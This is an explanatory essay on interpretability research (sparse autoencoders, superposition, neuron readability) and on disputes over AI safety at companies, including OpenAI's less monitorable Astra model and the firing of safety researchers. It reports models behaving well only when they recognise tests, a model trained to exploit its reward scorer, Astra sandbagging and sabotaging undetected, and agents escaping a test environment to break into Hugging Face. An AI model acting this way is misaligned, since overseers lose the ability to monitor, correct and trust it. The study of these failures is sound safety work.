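Most researchers who doubted the main interpretability method were able to stay in their labs and argue, whereas Yann LeCun left Meta over how to build AI. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to separate the concepts inside a neural network. In March 2025 it published evidence that a much simpler method did better on a task the team had chosen, and it cut back its work on autoencoders. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the best-known evidence that networks tangle concepts together, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the concepts were never badly tangled.

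### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, through dozens of layers. In each layer, a block of units called neurons takes the list as input, and each active neuron adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to it. The natural way to study the model would be to find out what each neuron does.

This worked for some neurons but not for others. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models also seemed to contain both kinds of neuron, those that respond to one thing and those that respond to several. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that fires on French text and another that fires on six unrelated phrases. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

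The leading explanation was superposition. A network has to keep track of more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a pattern across several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. Here is how two neurons could store three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 0 | 1 |
| Sarcasm | −0.6 | −0.8 |

A sarcastic passage with a strength of 5 sets the neurons to −3 and −4. To read a concept back, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the number in that concept's row, adds the results and changes any negative total to zero. For sarcasm this gives 1.8 + 3.2, or 5. French comes to −3 and chemistry to −4, so the network correctly treats both as absent. But someone who watched only the first neuron would see it react to both French and sarcasm, and would struggle to say what it was for.

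The scheme fails when concepts occur together. A sarcastic passage in French, with strengths of 5 for sarcasm and 3 for French, sets the neurons to 0 and −4. From these values, the network would detect weaker sarcasm (3.2) and no French. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time.

In a real model nobody knows the patterns. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to find them from a large sample of the first network's activity. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. If *x* is the list of numbers recorded from the model at one word, the encoder calculates how strongly each feature *i* is present:

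*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each feature's pattern *d*ᵢ by its strength and adds them up to make a copy of the original:

*x̂* = Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *c*

Training adjusts *w*, *b*, *d* and *c* to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the copy and the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features in use, and λ sets its weight. The patterns all have length 1, because otherwise tiny strengths paired with huge patterns would make the penalty meaningless.

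Suppose λ is 0.1 and the SAE has found the three patterns in the table. It can copy (−3, −4) exactly with sarcasm at 5, for a loss of 0.5. French at 3, chemistry at 4 and sarcasm at 10 also give an exact copy, but the loss is 1.7, so training favours the explanation with one concept. The penalty also makes the copy slightly inaccurate, because the loss is lowest with sarcasm at 4.95, where the error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.495. The formula doesn't specify how much error is too much.

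Anthropic (2023) reported the first widely noticed success with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its SAE separated 512 neurons of a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, most of which people could understand. Anthropic thought the next obstacle to understanding large models was "engineering rather than science" and described mechanistic interpretability as one of its longest-term bets on AI safety. DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities also built SAEs. These groups used different designs, but nearly all of them assumed that neurons are too tangled to read directly.

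### The early critics

Scepticism about mechanistic interpretability is older than SAEs. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, left it out of a 2021 list of open problems because he doubted it would work. Stephen Casper, Buck Shlegeris and others outside the large AI companies wanted researchers to judge interpretability by what it helped people do. Inside DeepMind, Rohin Shah discussed it at length many times with the interpretability team, and team members later said he had been right about many of these points well before they were.

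Bushnaq (2024) objected in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activity at one layer with an SAE's copy makes the model worse at predicting text. Bushnaq estimated that the model usually became no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. To study how features in different layers interact, researchers would have to insert several SAEs at once, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

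He thought many people outside the field had missed this because of how papers reported it. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0, deleting the layer's activity raises it to 10, and using the SAE's copy instead raises it to only 2.4. The paper can report that the SAE recovers 95 percent of the loss, since it avoids 7.6 of the 8 points of added error, but a far smaller model may also have an error of 2.4. Leo Gao, who worked on SAEs at OpenAI, agreed that scores like this are misleadingly high.

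By July 2024, Neel Nanda, who led DeepMind's team, had publicly replied that Bushnaq's point seemed true. He guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors, but said researchers didn't know how to evaluate them, which meant nobody could properly measure the progress of his team's major SAE programme. The programme continued for another eight months, and much of the work went into making more accurate copies with fewer features, which the team did know how to measure.

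By January 2025 the method's problems were well known among the people who worked on it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which had co-authors from Anthropic and DeepMind, described many of them. One known problem is feature absorption. An SAE might have a feature that fires on nearly all words beginning with S but not on "snake", because a separate feature for snakes fires on that word instead. Anyone who relied on the first feature would miss some cases without knowing it.

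### DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Nanda's team published results from a project that tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a language model. Some of the requests used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

The rival method was the linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. A probe that uses thousands of numbers can easily pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, such as the length of the harmful requests. The team expected a detector built from a few meaningful SAE features to avoid this problem and work better on new jailbreaks.

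One interpretability team tested whether features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could detect harmful requests as well as linear probes could. The probes were almost perfect, even on jailbreaks they had never seen. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples. About 20 features together did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks, and further training the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when the team trained them on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the detector needed. The team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

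Researchers at MIT found much the same around that time. They tested SAEs where they expected the method to have an advantage, such as when labelled examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being fooled several times by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a good simple method to compare with SAEs. They admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes their negative result more believable.

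SAEs could still be useful despite both results. Linear probes need labelled examples, and people can collect plenty of those for harmful requests. An SAE needs no labels, so it should be most helpful when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. DeepMind's team still rates SAEs as a powerful tool for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but said it had cut back its work on them because they did not justify how much the field was investing.

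### Proxy tasks and two-week checks

In December 2025 the team went further and gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Its researchers now start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and pick a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models where success should indicate progress on that problem. They can use any method that works, including just reading what the model writes.

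One of the DeepMind team's examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition and used a technique called steering to subtract it. The model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The subtraction itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour, although DeepMind's team doubted that it had. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than simple steering here, and DeepMind's team admitted that a year earlier it would have expected them to help.

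The team criticized itself for judging SAEs by how accurately they copied a model's activity with a given number of features, without knowing what any particular score meant. It thought that in the first six months after Anthropic's paper, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make a model's activity understandable. It had learned far more from testing specific predictions, such as the one about new jailbreaks.

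Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would get a perfect score on an easy test but miss a model that lies skillfully. The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how the task might differ from the real problem, and to change the task if it no longer reflects that problem.

Researchers on the team can still follow their curiosity, but they set a time limit first. They aim to know within about two weeks whether a direction is working. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task on which their insight makes a difference, preferably with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they may extend the limit once. The stopping rule is loose, because researchers who see signs of progress can decide to continue.

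A two-week limit probably wouldn't have prevented the team's mistake with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because the team was measuring the wrong thing. Anyone who checked in late 2023 would have seen features that people could recognise and called that progress. Comparing SAEs with linear probes revealed the problem. Linear probes were already an old method, so the team could have made a comparison like this a year earlier if it had thought to.

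The team acknowledges that its members disagree about how much open-ended research to keep, but they agree that some of the field should be doing it.

### The case for curiosity

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, thought it was a mistake to choose projects by asking how they would be useful within ten years. He worried that researchers who always ask this would avoid the questions that lead to breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, certainly not before they had come up with them.

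DeepMind's team conceded that he might be right about the biggest discoveries. It answered that curiosity-driven work is already too common in interpretability because most of the researchers enjoy it. The examples of Newton and Darwin also leave out people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. But the team couldn't say how many people in the field were really attempting ambitious reverse-engineering, so its claim that there are too many is a guess as well.

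Lindsey's team is better evidence for Ngo's view than Newton is. The team, which had only five members at the end of 2025, takes an interesting question about a model and tries whatever comes to mind until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. DeepMind's team called the group unusually successful but doubted that many others could work this way.

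In July 2026, Lindsey's group published a method that reveals which concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) motivated the method with a theory of human consciousness. Few managers would accept such a theory as a route to safer AI, but within five months other researchers were using the method to study individual neurons.

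### The blind auditing experiment

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic devised a way to test how well researchers could understand a model. They trained a model to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then gave it to four teams that did not know the goal. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

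This is a much harder test than explaining a behaviour everyone already knows about, because the teams couldn't adjust their explanations to fit the answer. SAEs helped find the goal, but so did a simple search through the training documents for passages with a suspicious meaning. DeepMind's team doubted that the data for a real model would contain such obvious clues. One of the experiment's designers thought that good results from simple methods make an SAE's success on the same task less impressive and suggest that interpretability as a whole is less important than people had hoped.

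Anthropic has since used this kind of test on a method that replaces SAE features with ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. Automated auditors that used these descriptions beat the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Anthropic also used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

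The training rewards descriptions that lead back to the right activity, even if they are false, so auditors have to confirm their findings by other means. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead researchers, had worked on the MIT tests that had results unfavorable to SAEs, and Anthropic evidently didn't hold that against him.

### Were the neurons ever tangled?

Most critics of SAEs had accepted that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and doubted only that SAEs could separate them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether this separation was necessary. They traced the circuits a model uses for particular tasks, meaning the connected parts that produce its answer, and could describe them with about as few neurons as SAE features. Roughly a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject, and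 finding them did not require training a second network.

Cammarata then challenged the evidence for superposition itself. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of neurons that detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. This was the only such circuit they showed or that he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

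The Goodfire researcher thinks the apparently unrelated things a neuron detects usually grew out of one another during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. The combination would seem arbitrary to anyone who looked only at the finished neuron. He has a simpler explanation for the neuron that detects both cats and cars, which he says responded to a V shape they share, according to the news site Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

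His most impressive evidence is a version of InceptionV1 that he retrained with the same size and training data but later design improvements. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version. This counts heavily against the idea that a network with too few neurons has to mix unrelated concepts. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smaller ones represented broader concepts, such as all cars, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

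The evidence from language models is less clear. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, researchers on an OpenAI project he had started could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons. But the two projects used different models and tools, and "one main job" can be defined loosely or strictly. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

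His employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, followed it with a more technical study. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activity they were studying in another Qwen model, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. A second model, given a description, predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, the simulation undid 73 percent of the damage that such a simulation could have undone. They agree that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

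The 95 percent figure comes from a fairly easy comparison between passages that fire the neuron and random text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of passage. Among 100,000 passages, it would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that fire the neuron, but also about 5,000 that don't. A safety team looking for a rare kind of dangerous behaviour would get mostly false alarms.

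inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models. The group asked how many neurons each model had to keep active at each token (a word or part of a word) to hold the increase in error to the same 2.9 percent. As models got larger they needed a smaller share of their neurons, which fits Goodfire's result. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still went up:

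| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, nobody could read 286,000 of them for each token. Researchers would still need to find the few that matter for a given question, or have AI systems do it. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure depends partly on which neurons it counted. The model sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons and to one shared group, which Goodfire left alone. With that group included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8 percent.

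Anthropic, whose work provided most of the case for SAEs, also published evidence in favour of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of the company's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it pushes the model towards "John". They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, or fewer.

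This question differs from the one that worried people in 2020. A neuron that adds one concept at one time and an unrelated concept at another would pass the test, but a list of what it does would still confuse a reader. Facts were also spread over many neurons, so researchers usually had to change a lot of them to make the model get a fact wrong, though the neurons involved were mostly related to the fact.

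Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on the kind of practical task that SAEs had done poorly on. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Like SAEs, neurons therefore tend to do worse than simple classifiers where labels exist, but they don't need the extra training that SAEs do.

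### What the sceptics say

The three best-known sceptics remained unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. According to Newsroom America's summary of their comments to *MIT Technology Review* and elsewhere, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture of interpretability.

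Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, just as someone might look up every word of a book and still not understand the plot. Cammarata accepts that nobody yet knows how much depends on combinations of neurons.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where information has to be compressed more, but not in the neurons. If so, some of the evidence can be reconciled, because Goodfire could be right about neurons while methods for untangling the residual stream are still necessary. DeepMind's team got its negative results with SAEs on the residual stream, so readable neurons would not explain those results.

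The choice of text may matter as well. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, points out that people originally wanted interpretability to explain and predict surprising behaviour in new situations. A model can lose 92 percent of its weakest activity and still predict ordinary text well, but the missing activity might matter in the unusual situations that worry safety researchers. Goodfire's studies also cover open models, and nobody outside the leading labs can check whether the findings hold for those labs' own models.

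Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Goodfire has held talks with OpenAI about a possible acquisition or partnership. Some of Goodfire's critics also have reputations at stake because they built their careers on methods that assume tangled neurons.

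### Why it took so long

DeepMind's team changed course about 17 months after Anthropic's paper and eight months after Bushnaq's post, whereas RCA took more than ten years to give up on the electron beam. DeepMind's decision was also easier because its tests required few resources, no product depended on SAEs, and its researchers could use most of their skills on other problems, unlike the managers of a small drug company with a single drug. The researchers still deserve credit for publishing a result that reflected poorly on their previous year's work. The people who had built the SAEs also did the testing, contrary to what Staw's experiment would predict. DeepMind has not said how many people it moved, so outsiders cannot verify the size of the change.

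Anthropic's response is less clear. It published the fellows' posts, and some of its newer methods don't use SAEs. But the fellows are not the team that originally bet on SAEs, and the company has not announced a change of priorities like DeepMind's. Anthropic may have gradually moved away from SAEs, or it may still think they are worth the money.

Hendrycks blames the delay on prestige, especially the field's deference to Olah. Some of the history supports this. A theory that shaped years of research relied heavily on one circuit that nobody seems to have re-examined for six years. Arora and colleagues published experiments in favour of neurons nine months before Cammarata's essay, yet the essay seems to have attracted far more attention, probably in part because of who wrote it. But deference can't explain why Nanda, who had once worked with Olah at Anthropic, led the move away from SAEs.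 Researchers had also produced superposition in small artificial networks, so the theory didn't rest on that circuit alone.

Poor measures explain more of the delay over SAEs than labs' desire to protect their own programmes. Bushnaq, Gao and Nanda all said in 2024 that the standard scores were misleading or hard to interpret, and opinions changed soon after people compared SAEs with linear probes. The MIT researchers, who had no SAE programme to protect, made the same mistake at first and corrected it through the same comparison.

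Cammarata mostly blames weak tools and badly designed networks for how messy neurons used to look. In 2023, a person rating neurons for Anthropic's paper gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any idea of what it did. Today an AI agent can run hundreds of experiments on a single neuron. That may well be why neurons now look cleaner, but researchers have also changed the models and the definition of a clean neuron, so nobody can yet say how much the tools contributed. Researchers could find out by using the 2026 tools on the 2023 models and keeping the 2023 scoring rules. To test the 90 percent claim, inneratom-ai plans to label neurons independently of Goodfire.

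## What happens when safety researchers object to a company's decisions about its models?

The DeepMind researchers who published poor results for sparse autoencoders were criticizing their own work, and no product depended on it. Safety researchers have worse news for their employer when they find that a product is dangerous or think the company is making it harder to control. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, about a month after it released a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. The researchers say it punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders, and OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. An older case at the tobacco company Philip Morris is easier to judge because Congress and a court later examined it.

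### Nicotine research at Philip Morris

Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, a behavioural psychologist, in 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine that would affect the brain in the same way but be easier on the heart. Paul Mele joined him a year later at the company's research centre in Richmond, Virginia. They put a thin tube into a vein of each of their laboratory rats and gave the rats a lever that delivered a small dose of nicotine through the tube. The rats learned to keep pressing the lever, but pressed it much less when it delivered salt water. Pharmacologists use this test to find out whether people are likely to abuse a drug.

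The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted a paper on the experiments in 1983, but Philip Morris made the two scientists withdraw it. Smokers were suing the tobacco companies, and evidence from a company's own lab that nicotine resembled addictive drugs could have helped the smokers' cases. In April 1984 managers told DeNoble and Mele to stop the experiments, kill the animals and close the lab. Both men left the company. Their confidentiality agreements kept them quiet until 1994, when Philip Morris released them from the agreements at the request of a congressional subcommittee. Two weeks before they testified, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told the same subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

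The company had a scientific argument, since the rats showed no clear signs of withdrawal when the nicotine stopped, and rats will also press a lever for harmless things such as saccharin. But that was a reason to publish the paper and let other scientists criticize it. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that tobacco companies had suppressed research on nicotine. The public did have some evidence, because scientists outside the industry had reported in 1981 that monkeys would work for nicotine. But the rat experiment that other labs came to rely on did not appear until 1989.

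A doubt about whether a method works is awkward for managers, but the company usually gains from settling it. RCA, for example, had nothing to gain from discs that didn't play. But when most of the harm from a product falls on people outside the company, the company may be better off if nobody discovers that harm.

Suppose the battery company, whose crushed cells may give off a poisonous gas, could prevent this for $50 million. If it has never tested for the gas, injured customers have a 10 percent chance of winning $200 million, an expected cost of $20 million. If the test results are in its files, their chance rises to 60 percent and the expected cost to $120 million. A company that cares only about money will pay for the fix once it has the results, but it would have been $30 million better off if nobody had run the tests.

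The methods that helped earlier labs are therefore less useful here. A rival team can show that a technical approach is wrong, and a stopping rule can end a failed project, but neither gives managers a reason to reveal something that will cost the company money.

### OpenAI before 2026

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. The company pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving the remaining members to other groups.

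Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, then reported that the team never received the promised share. Although the pledge specified a number, outsiders could not check whether it had been kept because only OpenAI had the figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike moved to Anthropic, which other dissatisfied OpenAI staff had founded three years earlier.

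The same month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence in the company's leaders, refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

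Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. It may never have carried out the threat, but the threat probably kept some people silent, though outsiders could not know how many.

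OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. Zvi recounts Aschenbrenner's version of events in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner had sent board members a memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI later accused him of leaking because he had shared a planning document with outside researchers. He said he had removed the sensitive parts and that OpenAI staff often asked outsiders for comments. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. Two and a half years later, both sides in another dispute gave accounts very similar to these.

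In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details about the risks. The lack of detail weakens such letters, although people who say they can't speak freely will find it hard to be specific.

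### Recurrent depth

The 2026 dispute was about how a new OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, reasons. Most language models are transformers, which pass the numbers for each token through a fixed stack of layers once and then write the next token. A result from the top layers can get back to the bottom ones only through what the model writes. A transformer with 100 layers can take roughly 100 steps of reasoning in sequence before it has to write something down, so it has to work through a hard problem partly in text, which people can usually read.

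A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. Suppose a model runs 60 of its 100 layers four times. Its depth rises from 100 to 280, because the other 40 layers still run once. If each layer does one step, an ordinary model would need to write at least 14 tokens to solve a problem that takes 1,400 steps in sequence, but the looped model could manage with 5. The rest of the reasoning takes place in long lists of numbers that nobody knows how to translate reliably.

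Companies like the technique because it makes models more efficient. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, notes that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models. Looping also doesn't have to make a model's reasoning unreadable. If the company limits the number of loops, a hard enough problem will still force the model to write down part of its reasoning.

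Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had warned about such designs in July 2025 in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. More than 40 researchers from rival companies, universities and nonprofits wrote the paper, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three people OpenAI later dismissed, were also authors but did not yet work there.

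"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" describes monitoring the chain of thought as a unique but fragile opportunity. A model that has to write out its plans may reveal that it intends to misbehave, and some models have written things like "Let's hack". The paper asks companies to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding which models to train and release. It also suggests that a company that goes ahead with a design whose reasoning people cannot monitor should record that decision in the report it publishes with the model.

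Korbak and colleagues wrote that developers "might consider" whether to proceed with such designs, but did not ask companies to rule them out. They warned that a firm promise to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could hinder better safety methods. They also said that a chain of thought showing no harmful reasoning is not strong evidence of safety, since the model may do that reasoning elsewhere.

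### The argument over Astra

The public learned about the loop on 1 September 2026, two days before the model came out, from The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Hashim (2026) reports in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far if the report was true. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, although the 2025 paper had not set so firm a limit.

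Several of the experts Kahn quotes or describes worried less about Astra itself than about imitation. If OpenAI sold a looped model successfully, they thought, other companies would probably copy it and run the loop more times, until nobody could follow the reasoning. Pachocki answered that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring and would say more about the design later. He and colleagues said the company had limited the loop to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the design. His reply addresses the worry about Astra better than the worry about imitation, because OpenAI can't limit what its competitors build.

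OpenAI did disclose the problem when it released the model on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages inside innocent-looking text. The model's full safety report called the drop in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

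OpenAI also said that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning more likely to behave as intended. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol.

Lower monitorability makes that comparison harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitors catch 80 of them, while Astra misbehaves in 80 and the monitors catch 40. Astra gets half as many flags, but it has misbehaved only 20 percent less. OpenAI's other tests gave similar results, so Astra may well be better behaved. But companies will find such claims harder to support as their monitors miss more misbehavior.

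Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that reading the chain of thought was OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. He said the company could rely on it less and less, for three reasons that did not include recurrent depth. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company has to supervise. They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. They are also much smarter when they write nothing down, because of better pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text).

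Pachocki and his critics therefore agreed that monitorability had fallen and that this was dangerous. They disagreed about how much the loop had contributed to the fall and how much monitorability a company may give up for a better or cheaper model. Experiments can help answer only the first question. OpenAI was also weakening a method it relied on for safety, so the dispute was partly about harm and partly about a core bet.

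OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, tracked two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Better pretraining and some changes to a model's design improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

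On this evidence, each side was partly right. Pachocki correctly predicted that monitoring would get harder even with an ordinary design, and the critics were right that design matters too. draganover, an outside analyst, reached much the same view in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) and asked every leading lab to publish how improvements in pretraining affect unwritten reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning; its test results are in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute also thought that no other method could yet fully replace reading the chain of thought.

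### The dismissals

OpenAI's safety staff faced another crisis that summer. In July the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. It opened internal records of the incident to Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, which is one reason outsiders were so alarmed about Astra.

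On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman about both problems. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting that OpenAI had given the investigators data on only one week of the operation, and said other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts by the agents on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had released a less monitorable model so soon afterwards, and whether the company had rejected any recommendations from its safety committee. He cited a social media post by Korbak for the claim that Astra was less monitorable.

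*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) describe the reasons each of the three says they heard.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer |
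|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Investigated the Hugging Face attack and worked with other companies on monitorability | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for work and did not remove it when she asked |

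On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leaders. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and allow open discussion between its researchers and others. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They also denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information.

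OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

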